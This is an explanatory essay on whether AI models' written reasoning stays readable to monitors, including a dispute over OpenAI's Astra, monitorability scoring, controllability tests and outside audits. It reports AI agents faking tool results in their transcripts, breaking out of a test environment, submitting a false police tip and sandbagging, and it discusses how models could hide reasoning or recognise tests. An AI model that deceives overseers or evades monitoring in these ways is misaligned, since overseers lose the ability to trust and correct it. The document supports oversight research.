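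Nobody outside OpenAI knows how far the number of loops could be increased. The online analysis includes a guess that Astra uses three or four, along with an AI-written summary of the research. According to that summary, a small experimental system ran up to 64 loops, while the largest published looped model used two. This hints that using many loops may not be worthwhile in large models, but the evidence is weak because the analysis's author had mostly not checked the summary, and the frontier companies do not publish their results.

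Researchers had established a norm, not the red line that Adler's accusation assumed. Whether Astra broke that norm depends on how it is worded.

| Possible rule | Did Astra break it? |
|---|---|
| No looped layers | Apparently yes |
| No more than 100,000 serial operations without text | Almost certainly not |
| No reward computed from the chain of thought | Not by OpenAI's account |
| A minimum monitorability score | Impossible to say, because nobody had set a minimum |

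"No looped layers" has the advantage Schelling saw in "no gas", since it leaves nothing to argue about. But it would forbid a shallow looped model while permitting a very deep ordinary one. Several critics were less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard with "thoughtful technical specifications".

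OpenAI's own commitment lacks such a specification. According to Gizmodo, the system card for Astra says the company "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but does not define the limit. Much like the red lines in the Beijing statement, the commitment names a property without setting a threshold for it.

### Holding someone responsible

In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) add the legal argument that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that developers must not gain capability by making their systems harder to scrutinise. Their examples, from 2026, include the Hugging Face break-in, Google's Gemini hacking several companies after it broke out of a testing environment, and Anthropic agents submitting a false tip to a real police department.

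A readable chain of thought could help investigators find out why the agent produced the false tip. The agent might have misread its evidence, followed a user's instruction, or invented the story to finish a task it had been rewarded for finishing. The tip would look the same in each case, so without the reasoning, investigators would have to guess. The cause matters because the user would bear much of the blame if they had asked for the tip, and the developer would bear more if training had produced the habit of inventing stories.

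Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that after the Hugging Face break-in, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together what had happened. The agents had also faked the results of software tools in their own transcripts. Greenblatt, who took part in the outside investigation, thinks agents capable of long hidden reasoning could have used this trick to build a false account that was very hard to detect.

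Even without readable reasoning, a court could hold a company liable for any damage its models do, regardless of why they did it, as the law already does with some dangerous activities. That would compensate the victims and give the company a strong motive to be careful, but it would not show anyone how to prevent the next incident. An unfaithful chain of thought could also mislead a court by suggesting an innocent motive that played no part in the model's action.

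For legal purposes, the rule would also need to require developers to keep records. Kahn describes another efficiency technique, Prefix Sliding, in which a model discards many of its intermediate steps while reasoning. Unlike latent reasoning, this technique produces text that the developer could save for investigators before the model discards it.

### Objections

The obvious objection is that companies would need more computing power. If looped models really need 50 to 90 per cent less, a company that gives them up would need two to ten times as much for the same performance. Companies might tolerate a twofold increase, but few would voluntarily accept a tenfold one. The true figure may be much lower. One reader of the paper on the largest published looped model put the model's speed advantage at about 30 per cent. Unreadable models also have drawbacks, because a company cannot safely give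 much work to an agent it cannot monitor. Pachocki expects general progress in AI to be limited increasingly by how much confidence developers have in monitoring.

Companies also have a commercial reason to hide a frontier model's written reasoning, because rivals can use it to train cheaper models. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this. But a company can hide the reasoning from its customers and still let monitors and inspectors read it, as OpenAI did with o1-preview.

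A rule that only careful companies follow would give the others an advantage. As with a promise to pause, the remedy is a rule that every company follows. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thought laws might be necessary to prevent a "race to the bottom", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). Pachocki also wants to turn voluntary frameworks into "widely mandated safety bars". In one respect, companies should find this rule easier to accept than a pause, because each benefits from being able to read its own models' reasoning. That benefit may not outweigh a large difference in cost.

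Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected more fundamentally during the Astra dispute that such a brittle technique is an unsound foundation for long-term safety and that nobody should make it a principle. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that it was fragile, but thought it "insane" to abandon it before there was something better. Marcus's reply is a persuasive reason to keep reasoning readable for now, but a company that passes a monitorability test might still relax its other precautions. Korbak and colleagues share that concern and recommend monitoring only as an addition to other safety work. The rule could therefore count a suspicious chain of thought against a model, but never accept a clean one as proof of safety.

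Better tools for reading a model's internal activity might eventually make the rule unnecessary. One OpenAI employee predicted in September that such tools would match chain-of-thought monitoring within a year. Greenblatt doubted this, and added that the tools might overtake monitoring only because the chain of thought had lost its value. Drafters don't need to settle this disagreement, because the rule can state that its limit on latent reasoning lifts only once another method catches at least as much misbehaviour in the same tests, with no more false alarms, including when the model is trying to hide it.

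## How legible and faithful is the reasoning of current models?

Anyone setting a minimum score for monitorability needs to know how today's models score. At the end of 2025, tests at OpenAI suggested that a monitor could learn a good deal from the written reasoning of most frontier models. By September 2026 the company's newest model was scoring worse than its predecessors, and in November its researchers predicted that later models would be even harder to monitor. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which wrote many of the tests and ran them mainly on its own models.

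Few of these tests measure faithfulness directly. Guan, Wang and colleagues observe in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) that complete faithfulness is hard or impossible to measure. Nobody has a readable record of the model's whole computation to compare with the text, so researchers test whether a monitor can use the text to predict something they can check. If the monitor can't, either the text lacks the relevant information or the monitor failed to understand it, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

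### Three kinds of test

The December 2025 study at OpenAI used 13 evaluations, with 24 task environments between them, of three kinds.

In an intervention test, researchers change one thing about a task and check whether a monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. For example, they might ask a model the same multiple-choice question many times and include a hint at a wrong answer half the time. If the model chooses that answer far more often when it sees the hint, the hint must have influenced it, and an informative chain of thought should show this. Intervention tests come closest to measuring faithfulness, because researchers know what caused the behaviour without relying on the model's account of it.

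A process test uses a problem that can be solved by only a few methods, such as a theorem that can be proved in two ways. Human experts list the possible methods, and the monitor has to work out which one the model used.

In an outcome-property test, a monitor uses a model's reasoning or actions to predict something researchers can reliably measure in the result, such as whether a program cheats to pass its checks.

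The 13 evaluations cover ordinary problem-solving as well as bias, cheating, lying and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily). OpenAI's models were very monitorable on most of them but did badly on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can spot reasoning about sycophancy. Averaging all 13 results would largely hide a failure like that, so a model could stay within a red line based on the average even if its reasoning was uninformative about the kind of misbehaviour that mattered most.

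### How the score works

OpenAI's score, g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches by the share of negative cases that it correctly leaves alone. (The square root of this product is the geometric mean of the two rates, hence the name.) In the hypothetical test described earlier, a monitor caught 45 of 50 runs that contained sabotage and wrongly flagged 19 of the other 950. Its score would be

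g-mean² = 45/50 × 931/950 = 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.88.

The table compares it with three useless monitors on the same 1,000 runs.

| Monitor | Sabotage caught | Innocent runs left alone | Accuracy | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the example | 90% | 98% | 97.6% | 0.88 |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 100% | 95% | 0 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 5% | 0 |
| Flags half the runs at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

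Accuracy is misleading here because sabotage is so rare that a monitor would be right 95 per cent of the time if it never raised an alarm. G-mean², the product of the share of sabotage caught and the share of innocent runs left unflagged, avoids this problem, but different mixes of the two kinds of error can give the same score. A monitor that caught 98 per cent of sabotage and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of innocent runs would also score 0.88. On 100,000 innocent runs it would raise 10,000 false alarms instead of 2,000, and a company might not have the staff to investigate them. A minimum g-mean² therefore could not replace separate limits on the rates of missed sabotage and false alarms.

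Intervention tests need an adjustment, because the model would sometimes have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it does so in 6 of 30 tries without the hint and in 18 of 30 with it. The hint raised the rate from 20 to 60 per cent, so it accounts for about (60 − 20)/60, or two thirds, of the 18 answers. It would be unfair to expect evidence of the hint in all 18 chains of thought when it probably changed only 12 of the answers. OpenAI's formula takes this ratio into account.

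### What the 2025 tests found

OpenAI concluded that most frontier reasoning models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". It tested its own models and three others whose full chain of thought outsiders can read: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small version of DeepSeek R1. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final answers.

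Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. This fits the argument that hard problems force a model to write out its reasoning, but longer reasoning also gives the monitor more text to search.

The results also depended on the monitor. When monitors examined GPT-5 Thinking, the larger and more capable ones usually did better, and those that could reason improved when they spent longer on the task. In a similar test with o4-mini, extra effort helped the monitor more when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers. Overseers can therefore detect more by using more capable monitors and giving them more time. But a company could also use a better monitor to keep its score steady while its models' reasoning became less informative, which makes it harder to base a red line on that score. Inspectors would have to use the same monitor every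 year, alongside the best one available.

To study the effect of size, the researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied a hundredfold. They gave all of them the same reinforcement learning in mathematics, science and coding, then compared models at the same level of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match a large one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. But using the small model this way takes more computation each time and may lose a little capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because the researchers trained each model only once, and one of them was far from the trend.

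Reinforcement learning did not seem to harm monitorability, which rose early in two of OpenAI's large training runs and then changed little. Two runs are not much evidence, and the researchers warned that much larger runs might have a different effect.

They also asked the model a follow-up question after it answered, such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint. This gave the monitor a second chain of thought to read and raised the scores, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly the first time. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the follow-up. The models' replies evidently revealed less than their reasoning, which is a good argument for giving inspectors access to the reasoning.

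### A correction for noise

In April 2026 Guan and colleagues published most of the tests, along with a correction to how they scored intervention tests. The original method kept every problem on which the intervention appeared to have a positive effect, but with 30 tries in each condition, many of those effects were due to chance.

Suppose a hint makes no difference on 1,000 problems. On roughly half of them, the model will by chance give the hinted answer slightly more often with the hint than without it. The old method would keep those problems and penalize the monitor for failing to find evidence of an influence that didn't exist.

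A stricter cut-off would remove most of these problems, but using the same tries to choose the problems and calculate the score introduces a subtler error. Problems chosen for their large effects are selected partly by chance, so the same tries would tend to overstate those effects. The new method therefore splits the 30 tries in each condition into groups of 18 and 12. It keeps a problem only if the effect in the group of 18 is at least 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate varies by chance. It then calculates the score from the group of 12, using only problems whose effect is also positive there. Of the 1,000 problems with no real effect, about 25 would pass the first step and about 12 would pass both.

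The correction changed one of the study's more worrying results, an apparent fall in monitorability on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) during a large reinforcement learning run. Guan and colleagues found that after about 600 training steps, the model had mostly stopped sandbagging and was getting questions wrong for ordinary reasons. Fewer than 10 per cent of the problems still showed an effect, too few for OpenAI to report a score.

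That removes the evidence of a decline, but it doesn't show that monitorability was maintained, because the test had no misbehaviour left to detect. This will happen more often as models behave better in tests, whether because they are safer or because they recognise the test. A red line based on a minimum score must therefore specify what happens when there is no valid score. If a missing score counts as a pass, a developer could pass without any evidence of monitorability, but if it counts as a failure, the rule would penalise well-behaved models. Inspectors could instead test ordinary reasoning, which requires no misbehaviour, but nobody yet knows how well such tests predict failures in real use.

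### Can a model control what it writes?

CoT controllability is how well a model can shape its written reasoning on request. Low controllability is reassuring, because a model that cannot follow simple instructions about its reasoning is probably not good at making it misleading either. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) measures controllability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lower case, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

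The 13 models in the study scored between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent. Many of them wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so they had not misunderstood the task.

In two families of open-weight models, larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off. Control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell during reinforcement learning, by more than a factor of ten in one small model trained only on mathematics. Telling models they were being monitored raised their scores slightly. An automated search for better prompts also raised scores, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

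OpenAI concluded that controllability was then unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring. It admitted that it did not know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low, and it recommended the test as an early warning.

Low scores might reflect a lack of practice. The following month, METR (2026) published research on whether further training could increase control. Fine-tuning on one set of instructions about reasoning raised scores on OpenAI's test by 5.9 per cent on average, or 5.0 per cent after the researchers removed an instruction that was very similar in training and testing. The gain was modest, and METR did not know whether it would extend to long tasks that involve tools. But it suggests that training can increase control even when the training and test instructions differ.

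### Astra's results

The early warning came within six months. OpenAI's system card for Astra gives these controllability scores for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Comparing chains of similar length matters because shorter ones are easier to control. Astra usually writes shorter chains than its predecessors, so the difference in everyday use may be larger than the table shows.

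Astra also did worse on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests, although its scores stayed almost perfect on some. Its shorter reasoning gives a monitor less information. The drop mainly affected monitors that read only the chain of thought. Korbak said the monitors the company uses in practice, which also see the model's actions, still worked reliably.

Another result in the system card supports the idea that models have to write down difficult reasoning. Researchers gave Astra an unrelated mathematics problem alongside its main task, and a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions detected the extra work every time. OpenAI took this as evidence that Astra cannot conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary text. The result is encouraging but limited, because the monitor was looking specifically for mathematics, while most real monitors have to watch for many things at once.

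The sandbagging results were worse. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not reliably catch an attempt by Astra to underperform covertly. This weakens every red line that depends on a capability test, because a low score may reflect deliberate underperformance.

The UK AI Security Institute tested what Astra could do without writing out its reasoning. It estimated that the model could solve mathematics problems that take a person around half an hour, far above the trend for earlier OpenAI models. The Institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate. It had little time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

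These results are the background to Pachocki's warning that September that OpenAI could rely less and less on the chain of thought. Pachocki says that monitoring it lets a company track the extra capability a model gains from reasoning in words, but not what the model can do without them. A model that needs written reasoning for anything that takes a person more than a minute leaves a trace on nearly every serious task, while one that needs it only for tasks longer than half an hour can do much more unseen.

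Pachocki also wrote that Astra was significantly better aligned than Sol, meaning more inclined to do what people intend. Axios observed that models might be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. Models may be both, but it is harder to establish that they are safer when they are harder to monitor. If a monitor finds fewer bad intentions in Astra's reasoning than in Sol's, Astra may have fewer of them or may write fewer of them down. Tests of the model's behaviour are better evidence of improvement, provided the model does not recognise them as tests.

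### Why OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined monitorability at each stage of building a model. The paper, by Pachocki, Korbak and 13 others, studied two proxies for it, CoT controllability and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning.

The paper found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at solving problems without written reasoning. This may be because a model that has learned more in pretraining can recognise an answer that a weaker one would have to work out, much as someone who knows the multiplication tables has less to write down. In the earlier formula for the minimum number of tokens, the better model would then need fewer steps for the same problem.

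Some changes in architecture had the same effect. The looping at issue in the Astra dispute is an obvious candidate.

Reinforcement learning and training data written by other models could both increase controllability. Model-written data might do this because it can contain examples of models discussing or adjusting their own reasoning. The result for reinforcement learning is more surprising, since the March study found the opposite. The two findings may be compatible, because the March result came from a small model trained only on mathematics, where nothing rewards control over style. Frontier models are also trained to follow instructions, use tools and work with other agents, and those skills might carry over to how they reason. If so, results from small, narrow training runs are a poor guide to frontier models.

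OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. It also called the two proxies, mental arithmetic and control over the chain of thought, imperfect. A model that is very good at mental arithmetic could still write out any plan for sabotage, and one that can write in lower case on request may never use that control to mislead anyone. Astra's lower scores on the monitorability tests are stronger evidence, because those tests directly measure whether a monitor can find what it is looking for.

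The link between perplexity and chain-of-thought monitorability has attracted the most attention, because perplexity keeps falling as companies improve pretraining. On 5 December, draganover (2026) compiled evidence that the two are strongly correlated in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, and called on every frontier company to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI had done. Correlation across released models cannot show how much of the effect is due to perplexity, because newer models also differ in their data, design and later training. Figures from more companies would help separate these causes.

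### Evidence from outside OpenAI

The UK AI Security Institute has the broadest outside view because it tests models from several companies before release. In May 2026, it warned that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected. This is important support for OpenAI's findings because the Institute has no product to defend and did not rely only on OpenAI's tests.

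UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that overseers can also use a system's actions and outputs as evidence. A system can therefore remain monitorable for some purposes after its reasoning stops being informative. For example, a company can still see an agent delete a database even if the agent never wrote down why.

Other failures are visible only in the reasoning. Monitoring the reasoning is most valuable when it is the main clue that something has gone wrong. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026), published in *Science News*, reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail in those cases.

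OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models during reinforcement learning, including GPT-5.4 Instant and two smaller models. Baker and colleagues had found in 2025 that penalising a model for bad thoughts can teach it to hide them. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that were harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern about the incident. A small amount of accidental grading therefore does not necessarily make a model's reasoning useless for monitoring, but a developer might repeat the mistake many times before noticing a gradual loss.

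### Can training restore monitorability?

If developers can train models to control their reasoning, they may also be able to train them to be more open about it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards the model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. They measure informativeness with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

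Suppose a model refuses half of a set of requests and answers the rest. Without reading its reasoning, an observer can only guess, and has one bit of uncertainty about each request. If the reasoning lets the observer predict the outcome correctly 90 per cent of the time, with both kinds of error equally common, the remaining uncertainty is

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.47 bits,

so the chain of thought provides 0.53 bits of information. The training rewards the model for increasing that figure.

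Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less informative, each in a different way. Monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

This is the best evidence so far that developers could reverse the decline, but it has two caveats. First, a chain of thought can predict an answer without revealing its cause. If a model settles on an answer because of a hint, it may then write a plausible argument that strongly predicts the answer but omits the hint. Intervention tests could check for this. Second, the method computes a reward from the chain of thought, which a ban on training practices would forbid. Bakker and Anwar's reward uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one, but the drafters of a ban would still have to decide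 whether to exempt it.

### Is it too late for a rule?

The trend could support arguments for or against a red line. It shows that companies are losing something valuable that no rule protects. But the loss may come with progress itself, in which case a rule would only delay it.

Developers can address several causes of the decline in monitorability. They can filter model-written data, avoid designs that do more computation between tokens, fix accidental grading of the reasoning, and accept the monitorability tax of using smaller models that reason for longer. If these causes account for most of the decline, requiring a minimum score could keep reasoning monitorable for years with tolerable trade-offs.

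If every fall in perplexity from better pretraining lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, a minimum score will eventually prevent companies from using better pretrained models at all, unless something else compensates. The rule would then limit general capability, even though no one had agreed to such a limit. Pachocki does not think the problems are necessarily insurmountable, and he hopes to combine chains of thought with monitoring of a model's internal activity. No company has yet shown that this combination can replace what Astra lost.

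On balance, the evidence favours adopting a rule soon and expecting it to be temporary. Even a rule that lasted only two years would make companies develop a replacement before they gave up readable reasoning. Waiting for better evidence also carries a risk, because each new model changes what people regard as normal. If regulators set the minimum for monitorability at Astra's level, they would accept the whole decline so far, and if they wait for its successor, they may accept more. They could instead base the minimum on an earlier model, such as Sol, and test it and Astra with the same monitor. On OpenAI's own figures, Astra would probably fail, so the company would have to improve Astra's monitorability, limit its use, or show that another method detects what the chain of thought no longer reveals.

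## How could outsiders verify that a model meets the rule?

A rule that relied on companies' own monitorability results would have the same weakness as the voluntary frameworks, because each company would be assessing itself. Outside inspectors could instead examine four kinds of evidence, all of which reveal information companies would rather keep from rivals.

| Evidence | Access the inspector needs | What it could establish | Secrets at stake |
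|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The code that runs the model, and a copy to run at different settings | The most computation the model can do between tokens | Layers, loops and other efficiency techniques |
| Training records | Reward code, samples of training data, saved versions of the model | Whether the developer rewarded the reasoning in the runs examined | Training tasks, data and methods |
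| Independent monitorability tests | Raw chains of thought from thousands of runs | How often a monitor catches misbehaviour in the tests | Written reasoning that rivals could train on |
| Logs of internal use | Transcripts, monitor alerts and records from the machines | Whether the model misbehaved in real work, and whether anyone noticed | Unreleased products and research |

### What an inspector would do

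A limit on a model's design is the easiest kind of rule to check. The inspector reads the code, counts the operations that must happen in sequence between one token and the next, and compares the total with the limit. With a looped transformer, the inspector would also have to run the model with extra loops to find the greatest depth at which it works. An inspector with this access could probably have settled the argument about Astra's depth within days. They could also have published only whether the model was under an agreed limit, which would help rivals much less than the number of layers. But a shallow model can still write misleading text, so passing would not prove that its reasoning was faithful.

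An inspector could check a ban on rewarding the chain of thought by testing the grading code. They would take a saved answer, replace the reasoning that led to it, and grade it again. If the score changed by more than the grader's usual random variation, the reward must depend on the reasoning. OpenAI might have discovered its accidental grading of reasoning sooner with this test. The test would not detect indirect pressure, though, or any violation in a training run that the company never disclosed. Training records are also commercially valuable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too sensitive to publish.

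Outsiders can already run most of OpenAI's monitorability tests, but Guan and colleagues held back those that rely on private or restricted data. Inspectors would need private tests of their own, because a developer can train on a published test, even by accident, and outsiders cannot repeat an unpublished one. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend secure test environments that keep the company from watching or influencing the tests and the auditors from leaking what they learn.

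Inspectors would also need the raw chain of thought, which even a government body may not get. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe how the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. The Institute could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

Logs of internal use have a big advantage over tests because they record real work. An inspector could draw a random sample of an agent's tasks, establish what it did, and check whether the monitor raised an alarm when it should have. The record of what the agent did has to come from the machines it used, because an agent can falsify its own transcript, as the agents in the Hugging Face break-in did. The logs are also useful only if they are complete, because a company could run some agents outside its logging system and still show the inspector a perfect record.

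### Why a passed test is weak evidence

Suppose inspectors give a model 3,000 independent tasks drawn from the kind of work it normally does. They count a failure whenever the model does something harmful that the monitor misses, and they find none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)<sup>3,000</sup>. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/3,000</sup> ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

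If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. A model with that rate would pass the same test about once in 20 attempts. If people give the model ten million tasks a day, it could still fail up to about 10,000 times a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 trials cannot show that. When no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. To lower the limit to one failure a day, inspectors would need about 30 million trials without a failure, as many tasks as the model does in three days of use.

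Even the limit of 10,000 depends on assumptions that may be false.

| What happened in the 3,000 trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day in ten million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No failures, all trials independent | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| One failure, all trials independent | 0.16% | 16,000 |
| No failures, but the model recognised 90% of the trials as tests and behaved well in those | 1% | 100,000 |
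| No failures, but the trials were 100 near-copies of each of 30 scenarios | 9.5% | 950,000 |
| No failures, but the model recognised every trial as a test | No limit | Unknown |
| No failures, but the company uses a different model | No limit | Unknown |

The figure for near-copies assumes that the model always does the same thing in every version of a scenario, so inspectors learn no more from 3,000 trials than from 30. Even if the correlation between versions of a scenario is only 0.1, the 3,000 trials provide only as much information as about 275 independent ones, and the highest plausible rate is about 1.1 per cent.

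A test is informative only if the model doesn't recognise it as a test, and inspectors will not know how many tests the model recognised. Souly and colleagues examined whether models can distinguish tests from real use and whether they do so unprompted. Inspectors can search a model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested, but a model that controls its reasoning well may leave them out.

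The company may also be using a different model from the one it submitted. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers maintain many versions at once, including research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. Changing a filter or the tools a model can use may alter its behaviour even if its weights stay the same. If a company sends 1 per cent of its traffic to an untested version, the inspectors' limit does not apply to 100,000 tasks a day.

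Monitorability scores are even less certain, because the detection rate is estimated only from runs in which the model misbehaves. A monitor that catches all 50 cases in a test could still miss up to 5.8 per cent of them in the long run. For tests that do not involve an intervention, OpenAI reports a score if there are at least three positive cases. That may be enough for a research chart, but a red line would need a much higher minimum, because a monitor that caught all three could still miss up to 63 per cent.

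Tests just before release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor, long before any customer uses it. The danger also depends on company procedures that inspectors can't learn about from the finished model alone, such as whether monitors cover every internal use and what staff do when an alarm goes off.

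### How much assurance would the rule need?

Brundage and 47 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and staff from METR and Apollo Research, propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs below are very rough estimates, and the dates are what the group considered possible in January 2026.

| Level | Typical access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Cost and readiness |
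|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months of querying several versions, with chains of thought | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000; already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with some access to internals, samples of training logs, and staff interviews | Sloppy practices and cherry-picked results | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
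| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to models, records and relevant staff | Most concealment, including major hidden training runs | Tampering with chips or with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with surprise inspections, several independent teams, and tests of the chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

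An AAL-1 audit would let auditors run a monitorability test, because it includes access to the chain of thought. But they would largely have to trust the company about which model they were testing. At AAL-2, they would also repeat some of the company's own tests and compare statistical patterns in the outputs of the audited and deployed models to confirm that the two match. That would be enough to verify that a named model meets a minimum score, provided the company is honest.

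A ban on certain designs or training practices takes more to verify, because it applies to everything the company trains, including models it has not mentioned. Only at AAL-3 could auditors expect to find a major hidden training run. They would do this partly through compute accounting, comparing the computing power a company has with the use it has recorded. For example, 100,000 chips provide three million chip-days in a 30-day month. If 95 per cent of that is accounted for, the missing 150,000 chip-days could be 5,000 chips running all month. At a modest 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second each, those chips would do about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is over the draft treaty's limit for a training run.

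A binding red line on reasoning should aim for AAL-3, because a company that could lose a model it has paid for has a strong motive to deceive its auditors, and an AAL-2 audit assumes that it isn't actively doing so. For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Regulators could start with AAL-2 audits of the minimum score and extend them to training as methods improve, but until then a determined company could probably evade the ban.

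Two of the paper's other proposals would suit this rule. First, each audit would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version and safety settings, and its certificate would lapse or be downgraded if those conditions changed materially. Second, auditors, like financial auditors, would draw an adverse inference when a company refused access without good reason, so a company could not pass simply by keeping inspectors out.

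### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a company with access close to that of its staff. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) assigns them to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and their training processes. It compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

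Anthropic named Accenture as its first partner within days. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. That is far more than even the highest level of audit should cost, so money need not be the main obstacle. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

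METR's team followed on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, while Anthropic kept the right to require METR to redact some sensitive findings. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. Both reports can be true because METR can publish a conclusion without all the evidence for it, as it did in its heavily redacted November assessment.

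OpenAI's version is narrower. Sam Altman promised "employee level" access in September, but the programme OpenAI announced on 16 November appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four partners: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

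Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the closest thing to an inspection under the reasoning rule. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the company's control over them or their successors. One of their four questions is whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise of access to selected models and saved training versions, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, and behaviour flagged by its monitors. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

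Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also review selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It accepts no payment from OpenAI.

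OpenAI can still withhold a lot. It approves the individual evaluators and decides whether to grant requests for further access. It can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

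The evaluators negotiated some protection against these limits. Transluce will publish a list of the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it affected Apollo's conclusions.

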